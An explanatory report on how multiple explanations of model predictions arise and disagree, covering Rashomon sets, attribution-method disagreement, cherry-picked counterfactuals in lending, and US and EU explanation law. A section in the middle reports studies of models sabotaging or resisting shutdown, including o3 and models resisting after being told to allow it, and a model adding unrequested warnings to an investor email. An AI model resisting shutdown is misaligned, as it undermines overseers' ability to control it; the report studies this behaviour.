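A researcher who saw only the first rule would wrongly conclude that missed rent is irrelevant, and one who saw only the second would make the same mistake about job loss. Among borrowers who kept their jobs and paid their rent, 20 percent defaulted. The rate was 50 percent among those who kept their jobs but missed rent, and also among those who lost their jobs but paid rent.

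Chance decides which rule the researcher sees. If 28 instead of 25 of the 50 people who had only lost a job had defaulted, the first rule would have made six fewer errors than the second, and software that selects the best single-variable rule would have chosen it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), an overview of research on Rashomon sets, warns that researchers who each rely on one model can draw different conclusions from the same data.

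The ranges can also mislead. Reliance on each variable runs from 0 to 27, so either one seems dispensable, but every good rule uses at least one of them. The researcher has to look at the two columns together to see this. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) proposes recording the importance of every variable for every good model and plotting the variables against each other in pairs. In the example, the two reliances always add up to 27, so a model that relies less on one variable relies more on the other. In the paper's experiments on criminal justice, marketing and image data, a variable's importance could change dramatically between models of about equal accuracy.

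The rules give different predictions only for the 100 borrowers who have one problem but not the other, so a researcher following Platt's "strong inference" would study those borrowers next. But no measure of importance can show whether losing a job caused people to miss their rent, or whether a third problem caused both.

#### A gene linked to HIV

The range of a variable's importance across good models can depend on which sample of the data is used. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not depend on it. In a new sample drawn from the same data, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, and every good model seemed to depend on it.

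To address this, they draw many such samples, find the Rashomon set for each and combine the results into one distribution. A researcher can then see how often a variable reaches a given level of importance across models and samples. In data from people with HIV, the method identified a gene that helped predict the amount of virus and that researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV.

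A gene that matters across many models and samples is a safer lead than one that matters in a single model. However, resampling reuses the same patients, so anything unusual about them will affect every sample. Testing the gene on new data would require other patients or a laboratory experiment. The case also doesn't show whether a single model would have missed the gene.

### Features in medical images

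Lang and colleagues (2024) looked for new hypotheses in photographs of eyes and in chest X-rays. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical uses of generative AI, describes how they trained a model to make a prediction from the images, then used an image generator to find the main visual features that affected the prediction and show how an image would look with more or less of each. A panel of experts from several disciplines then considered what might explain each feature.

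Some features were signs that doctors already knew, such as an enlarged heart. Others were new and medically plausible, including differences between the retinas of men and women. The panel also recognised misleading features, such as eye makeup, which a model partly relied on to predict low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye.

Showing the features separately probably helped here. If one picture had combined makeup with a real sign of anaemia, the experts would have found it harder to accept the sign and reject the makeup. But Lang and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of display, and their method produces hypotheses and is not designed to establish causes. Expert review is also better at catching familiar errors than unfamiliar ones. Everyone on the panel knew what makeup was, but they might have mistaken a quirk of one hospital's camera for a discovery.

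### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Safety researchers form hypotheses about language models' behaviour in much the same way. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. One possible explanation is self-preservation.

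Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested another explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The model was told to finish the problems and, in some versions, to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. It was not told which instruction mattered more. The researchers ran five versions of a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 1,000 times each.

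| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The hypothesis came from reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. When the model did not comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In many of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

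A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and also resisted after finishing the problems. Gemini did neither, and o3 and a smaller OpenAI model also complied every time in the last three versions. These results are strong evidence against a robust survival drive in this test, although the researchers do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

A reader commenting on the study suggested a third explanation, that the model may avoid shutdown because a computer that is switched off can't finish the task, and comply only when an explicit instruction outweighs that consideration. This explanation fits every row of the table as well as unclear instructions do. The difference matters because developers can clarify one instruction but can't foresee every situation in which avoiding human control would help a model finish its work. Testing self-preservation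 against only one alternative did not reveal that these two explanations fit the results equally well.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports later tests on a wider set of 13 models, with more than 100,000 trials in total. Clearer instructions affected the models' behaviour, but some models still resisted shutdown when explicitly told to allow it. The instructions may still have been unclear, since Google DeepMind had found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than its own. But if researchers can always blame the wording, no result will count against their explanation. Asking independent people to rate the clarity of each instruction before the test would help prevent this.

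#### When several motives operate at once

Sometimes several explanations are each partly right. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. A file showed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, the model added warnings to the email.

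After reading the model's reasoning, the researchers listed possible motives, including ethics, the law, and protecting investors or the company. They then edited the documents and instructions to remove the grounds for each motive.

Removing the ethical content reduced the warnings from 65 to 35 percent. Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors reduced them by only about 10 points each, and removing the concern for the company had almost no effect. The warnings fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers removed several motives together. Someone who had tested only the ethical explanation would have seen a large drop and might have stopped there, leaving more than half of the behaviour unexplained.

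Changing the recipient also suggested that ethics did not fully explain the warnings. The model added them to 88 percent of emails to the company's board but only 23 percent of emails to a regulator, who could have acted on the ethical problem.

Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the warnings from 18 to 13 percent after the researchers had removed other motives. They call this drop notable in their summary but minimal in their detailed results. An effect this small, found after trying many combinations, could easily be due to chance and needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

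A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* disputed another of its conclusions, that confusion explained some of o3's behaviour. The researchers replied that they regretted phrasing the claim so strongly, since they could not read o3's full reasoning. They had published their test materials, which lets other people look for such errors.

#### Does another kind of explanation help?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, compared investigators with and without an additional kind of explanation, which the case reports do not do. They asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Some agents could read only the transcript, while others also had tools for interpreting the model's internal activity. The tools did not improve the predictions. This is evidence against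 assuming that another kind of explanation leads to better hypotheses, but the study tested AI agents, not scientists, and scored their predictions without counting new ideas.

### More candidates, more false leads

The case reports probably give too favourable an impression, because researchers are more likely to publish a lead that worked out than one that didn't. Several explanations produce more leads of both kinds than a single explanation does. If a test wrongly passes 5 percent of false hypotheses, and a researcher tests 20 independent false hypotheses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

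How much this matters depends on how many of the extra hypotheses are true. Suppose two hypotheses are true in a list of ten, five are true in a longer list of 100, and the test detects 80 percent of true hypotheses.

| | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 1.6 | 4 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 0.4 | 4.75 |
| Share of passing hypotheses that are true | 80% | 46% |

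The longer list yields more discoveries, but most of the hypotheses that pass are now false, so it supports only the first half of the claim about hypotheses. Candidates that come from variation between reruns would lower the share of true hypotheses further.

The researcher can use a stricter threshold, but that also makes true hypotheses harder to detect. Another option is to use fresh data to retest every hypothesis that passed. Of the 8.75 hypotheses that passed from the longer list, about 3.2 true ones and 0.24 false ones would pass again, so 93 percent of those that passed both tests would be true.

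Hypotheses do have to be tested on fresh data. Ludwig and Mullainathan use a simple case to show how easily people find patterns that hold only in the examples they happen to see. Suppose people differ in 20 yes-or-no features, and only one of them affects a judge's decision. A jailed and a released defendant will differ in that feature and, on average, in about half of the other 19. Across five such pairs, fewer than one irrelevant feature on average will differ every time. But if people differ in 1,000 features, as faces easily might, about 31 irrelevant ones will. Checking these against the same examples can't rule them out, because they fit those examples perfectly. Altered pairs of faces reduce the problem because the two faces in a pair differ in little besides the alteration.

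Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a false lead can still be worth having, because disproving a plausible correlation is useful. That depends on how long the disproof takes. Researchers can quickly run a language model another thousand times with a changed prompt, so they can test a long list of possible motives. Testing whether a gene affects HIV may take a laboratory months or years, so a short list of leads that hold up across many models is more useful there than a long one.

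## What practitioners report and what deployed systems do

Data scientists often have several explanations of one prediction because they run several methods. People refused credit usually get a short list of reasons that the lender selected. In both cases someone has to choose among the possible explanations. In most experiments, researchers control that choice by deciding what participants see.

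### How data scientists handle conflicting explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

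The interviewees mostly looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared across methods. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these views, four of which compare lists of top features. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal as follows.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
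|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (against approval) | Income (for approval) |
| 2 | Debt (against) | Missed payments (against) |
| 3 | Missed payments (against) | Time in job (against) |

- Feature agreement is the share of features on both lists. Income and missed payments are, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, which leaves income, for 1/3.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same direction, which leaves missed payments, also for 1/3.
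- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction, so it is 0.

The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME's and a version of SHAP's rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

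Some of these measures should be compared with chance. High feature agreement on the defendants' records is weak evidence that two methods agree, because the records had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Two lists of five drawn at random from seven features share 71 percent of them on average, and always share at least 60 percent.

The gradient methods fell into two pairs, with strong agreement within each pair but not between them. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure how sensitive the model is to each feature, formed one pair. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value formed the other. The refused-loan formula shows why the pairs disagreed. The score changes by 0.1 for each unit of income and −0.2 for each unit of debt, so it is more sensitive to debt. Multiplying these rates by the applicant's income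 of 40 and debt of 20 gives +4 and −4, so the two features matter equally by that measure.

#### Choosing a favourite

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose the SHAP explanation in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7 percent. In about a third of answers, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition.

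Choosing between explanations by intuition defeats much of the purpose of having a second one. A loan officer who expects income to matter will keep the explanation that puts income first. One participant noticed that a method had picked out only age and race, which might be a sign of biased data. An analyst who rejected that explanation as implausible could miss the possible bias.

The survey also asked practitioners about their own work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered disagreement between explanations. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's figure that 86 percent used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do therefore comes from 12 of 14 people. The abstract of the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024), makes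 the weaker claim that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

### Later surveys

These interviews took place before language models became common at work, so the figures are best treated as historical. Two later studies suggest that practitioners still lack good ways to choose between explanations, although neither measured how often explanation methods conflict.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people about a recent project in which they used explanation methods. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. About 53 percent cited ease of use or good documentation, 47 percent cited popularity, and only 29 percent cited rigorous research. Nearly a quarter did not know which method to choose, and 44 percent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About 15 percent did not check whether their explanations were correct but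 expected them to be, because the explanations matched their expectations.

Even so, just over three quarters of respondents said the methods had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. About 70 percent of respondents worked at universities, so the results may not apply well to banks or hospitals.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports on interviews with 15 experts on language software, conducted between December 2023 and September 2024. Some used extra methods alongside LIME or SHAP, mostly to get another type of explanation or to compare results. But 11 of the 15 thought their methods were not sufficient for their goals, and some said comparisons were hard without benchmarks.

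When explanation methods disagree, practitioners could investigate further instead of choosing one explanation. *XALIGN* recommends doing this before acting on a prediction, and treating agreement as some evidence that an explanation is not a quirk of one method. In its German credit example, LIME and two versions of SHAP gave similar patterns for the loan's duration and amount. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods, because both versions of SHAP estimate the same kind of quantity.

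Another approach is to change the model itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much explanation methods disagree. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but once developers train a model for agreement, that agreement is no longer good evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### When the lender chooses the reason

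A data scientist who picks a convenient explanation while debugging a model mainly misleads colleagues, who also want the model to work, but a lender and an applicant it has refused share fewer interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after a prediction can't serve their purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Since there is no single correct explanation, the provider can produce ones that the applicant cannot contest.

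Suppose the bank's model adds 1 to the score of every man:

score = income/10 − debt/5 + 1 if the applicant is a man

A woman who earns 40 and owes 20 scores 0, and the bank refuses her a loan. Any one of three changes would have got her the loan: an income of 50, a debt of 15, or being a man. The bank can hide the discrimination by telling her only about the income. She can check that explanation by earning more and reapplying, and it will prove correct.

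Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show the counterfactuals that ten algorithms produced for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found none, DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, another method changed only the bank account, and another changed all 14 features, including sex. A lender could therefore include or leave out any feature it liked by switching algorithms.

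The example also shows that an explanation can raise a false alarm. A counterfactual that changes all 14 features doesn't show that sex mattered, because some of the other 13 changes might have been enough to change the prediction.

Companies may have motives other than hiding discrimination when they choose an explanation. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a company could give some groups easy, practical advice and others advice they can't follow, so that fewer unwanted applicants return. A company could also tell a rejected job applicant to learn Python and place an advertisement for a Python course beside that advice. These scenarios show that abuse is possible, but they are not documented cases and don't show how common it is.

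Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations vary when the method is rerun, which gives the provider another way to choose which explanation to show. If a sensitive feature appears among the top reasons in 80 percent of runs, there is an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten runs leaves it out. A lender could keep a run that omits the feature and delete the others.

### Does showing everything prevent this?

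One remedy is to give the applicant every explanation, so that the lender can't choose which ones to show. In the example, a list of all the single changes would expose the bank's use of gender. But most models have too many counterfactuals to list, and if the bank sets DiCE to hold gender constant, even a list of 100 won't include a change of gender.

The bank would also have a good excuse for leaving gender out, since a list meant to help applicants should omit things they can't change. But many of the features that matter most for detecting discrimination are ones applicants can't change, so a regulator needs a search that covers every feature.

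A regulator with access to the model may not need explanations for this test. It can submit the same application twice, changing only the gender, and see whether the decision changes. That would catch the bank in the example, but not a model that used a stand-in for gender, such as a history of part-time work.

### Does fixing the rule beforehand prevent it?

The other remedy is to commit to a rule, such as "always report the counterfactual that changes the fewest features". *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's real rule, and examines whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picking.

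A lender that sees the possible counterfactuals before picking a rule for choosing among them can defend different choices. Hinns and colleagues give an example of a woman with an income of 25,000 and a temporary job, for whom a lender has found five counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changes raises her income to 28,000 and changes her gender to male. The closest one by a common measure of distance raises her income to 26,000, gives her a permanent job, makes her a year older and leaves her gender unchanged.

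Committing to a rule in advance prevents the lender from making that switch, but the lender may already know which rule suits it. The distance measure in the example counts a change of gender as much as a change from the lowest to the highest income among the options. Such a rule will often keep gender out of the explanation without the lender interfering in individual cases. Someone other than the lender should therefore choose the rule, or at least approve it.

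Hinns and colleagues also used census data to test whether an auditor could detect a provider selectively choosing explanations. In their scenario, the provider ran DiCE with ten random starting points per person and secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor had the code and the starting points. When the provider claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could show from ten cases that this claim was often false.

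When the provider instead claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the same ten cases did not expose the manipulation, because many counterfactuals tied. Eight of the first 100 cases did. If 8 percent of all cases expose it, an auditor who checks ten at random will miss the manipulation 43 percent of the time. Checking 36 would reduce that to about 5 percent.

Detection was much harder when the auditor did not know the random starting points. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs, so an auditor looking only at quality scores could easily mistake the manipulated explanations for the honest ones.

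Even a perfect match with the stated procedure doesn't prove the provider was honest, because it might have tried several procedures and disclosed the one it liked. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust reproducible, standard procedures more than attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. Goethals and colleagues also call for standards, along with independent audits and simpler models in high-stakes decisions. They accept that disclosing the method and its settings would reduce the room for manipulation but not eliminate it.

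Fixing the rule limits selective disclosure if the procedure gives the same result every time, the lender commits to it before seeing any cases, and the auditor checks enough cases. Without those conditions, the lender's promise is hard to enforce.

### Credit-refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give several reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

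The lender has to give the principal reasons. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Regulation B makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, proposed changes on matters such as discrimination claims and special lending programmes, but none to these notice requirements.

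The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". It cites no experiment for this judgement about what applicants can use. For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, even if that means listing more than four.

These reasons are more like a short feature attribution than a set of counterfactuals. Like the ranked list in the career-counselling experiment, a notice does not have to give the applicant a target to reach. It may list "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against the applicant.

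#### Two permitted ways to rank the reasons

Under the commentary, lenders can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. They can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either comparison.

The two methods can rank the reasons differently. For example, under the original bank formula, without the bonus for men, applicants who just pass might earn 42 and owe 15 on average, for a score of 1.2.

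| Compared with | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (earn 60, owe 15) | 0.1 × (40 − 60) = −2 | −0.2 × (20 − 15) = −1 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed (earn 42, owe 15) | 0.1 × (40 − 42) = −0.2 | −0.2 × (20 − 15) = −1 | Debt |

The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to reapply, because it shows where they fall short of an approval. If there are only two factors, both would fit on the notice, but with 20, the choice of comparison could determine which ones the applicant never sees. A lender that could change methods from case to case could again pick its reasons, so regulators have good grounds to want one method applied to everyone.

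Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the score, which often comes from another company's model, while the reasons under Regulation B explain the lender's decision. The commentary does not let lenders substitute one list for the other. An applicant can therefore receive explanations of two different models in the same letter, and may not realise that a better score will not necessarily change the decision.

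### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law puts more emphasis on a person's right to ask. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula would not meet that standard.

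The court suggested that a company might meet this standard by explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is essentially a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not require this format or a particular number of explanations. The court also ruled that a company can't refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

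| | US credit notices | GDPR after the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The lender sends the reasons or explains how to get them | The person asks |
| What the person learns | The principal reasons for the refusal | How the system used their data to reach the result |
| Number of explanations | No fixed number, but more than four are thought unlikely to help | No number specified |
| Secrecy | The lender need not explain how each factor counted | An authority or court weighs trade secrets case by case |

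Newer EU laws add to these rights. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can also give their own view and request a review of the decision. The AI Act of 2024 gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. None of these laws requires a lender to give more than one explanation of a decision.

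### Do recipients understand the reasons?

Half a century of American credit notices could have produced excellent evidence on whether people benefit from being given several reasons. But none of the studies described here followed refused borrowers to find out whether they understood their notices, changed anything as a result or got credit later.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered explanations in light of the GDPR. Some found a SHAP chart uninformative or too difficult, and two thought it might mislead people. They saw it as only partly suitable for contesting a decision, although one participant pointed out that customers can contest a decision without understanding the explanation. If experts struggle with such a chart, many applicants probably will too. But a lender's notice lists reasons in words, so this result is weak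 evidence of how well people understand notices.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44 percent of practitioners had found it hard to understand the results of explanation methods themselves or to explain them to end users. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanations from leading machine-learning conferences, and only about 11 percent reported a study with human users.

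A lender could collect better evidence fairly easily. It could send every refused applicant the reasons the law requires and add two counterfactuals to half of the notices, chosen at random. It could then compare how many people in each group reapplied, were approved and repaid, to see whether the extra explanations helped. Measuring approval alone would not be enough, because some people might take out loans they couldn't afford.

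### Why institutions limit the number

Lenders have their own reasons for giving few explanations. Providing enough counterfactuals risks revealing a decision rule and letting applicants game it. Upadhyay and colleagues note that institutions also regard their rules as proprietary.

A ranked list of reasons reveals less, because someone who learns that income mattered more than debt still doesn't know what level of either would be enough for approval. The list is therefore safer for the lender but less useful to an applicant who needs a definite target.

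The fear that applicants will game the model deserves only limited weight. If an applicant pays off debt because of the bank's explanation, and debt makes default more likely, the bank gains a safer customer. Gaming is a problem when people can change what the model measures without changing their risk of default, for example by moving money into an account for a week before applying. A lender could often deal with this by measuring something harder to fake.

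Limiting each person to one or two counterfactuals also protects a rule less than it seems to, because applicants can share them. Hinns and colleagues mention journalists or groups of recipients pooling their explanations to look for manipulation. Ten people with two counterfactuals each can pool as many as one person with 20. The limit slows discovery and requires cooperation, but a large lender sends out too many explanations to rely on the limit to keep a simple rule secret.

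Luyten and colleagues point out that explanations based on several models require running many models at once, which takes more computing power and can slow a system down. Developers also have to test an update separately on each model, because it may affect them differently. A lender that explains one model in several ways avoids most of this extra computing and testing.

A lender that sends out only two counterfactuals to keep its rule secret can also choose the two least embarrassing ones. The court's approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggests a way to guard against this while keeping the rule secret. The lender could give each applicant a few practical suggestions and give a regulator, in confidence, the model, the selection procedure and an unrestricted set of explanations. The regulator could then check whether the short list was fair.
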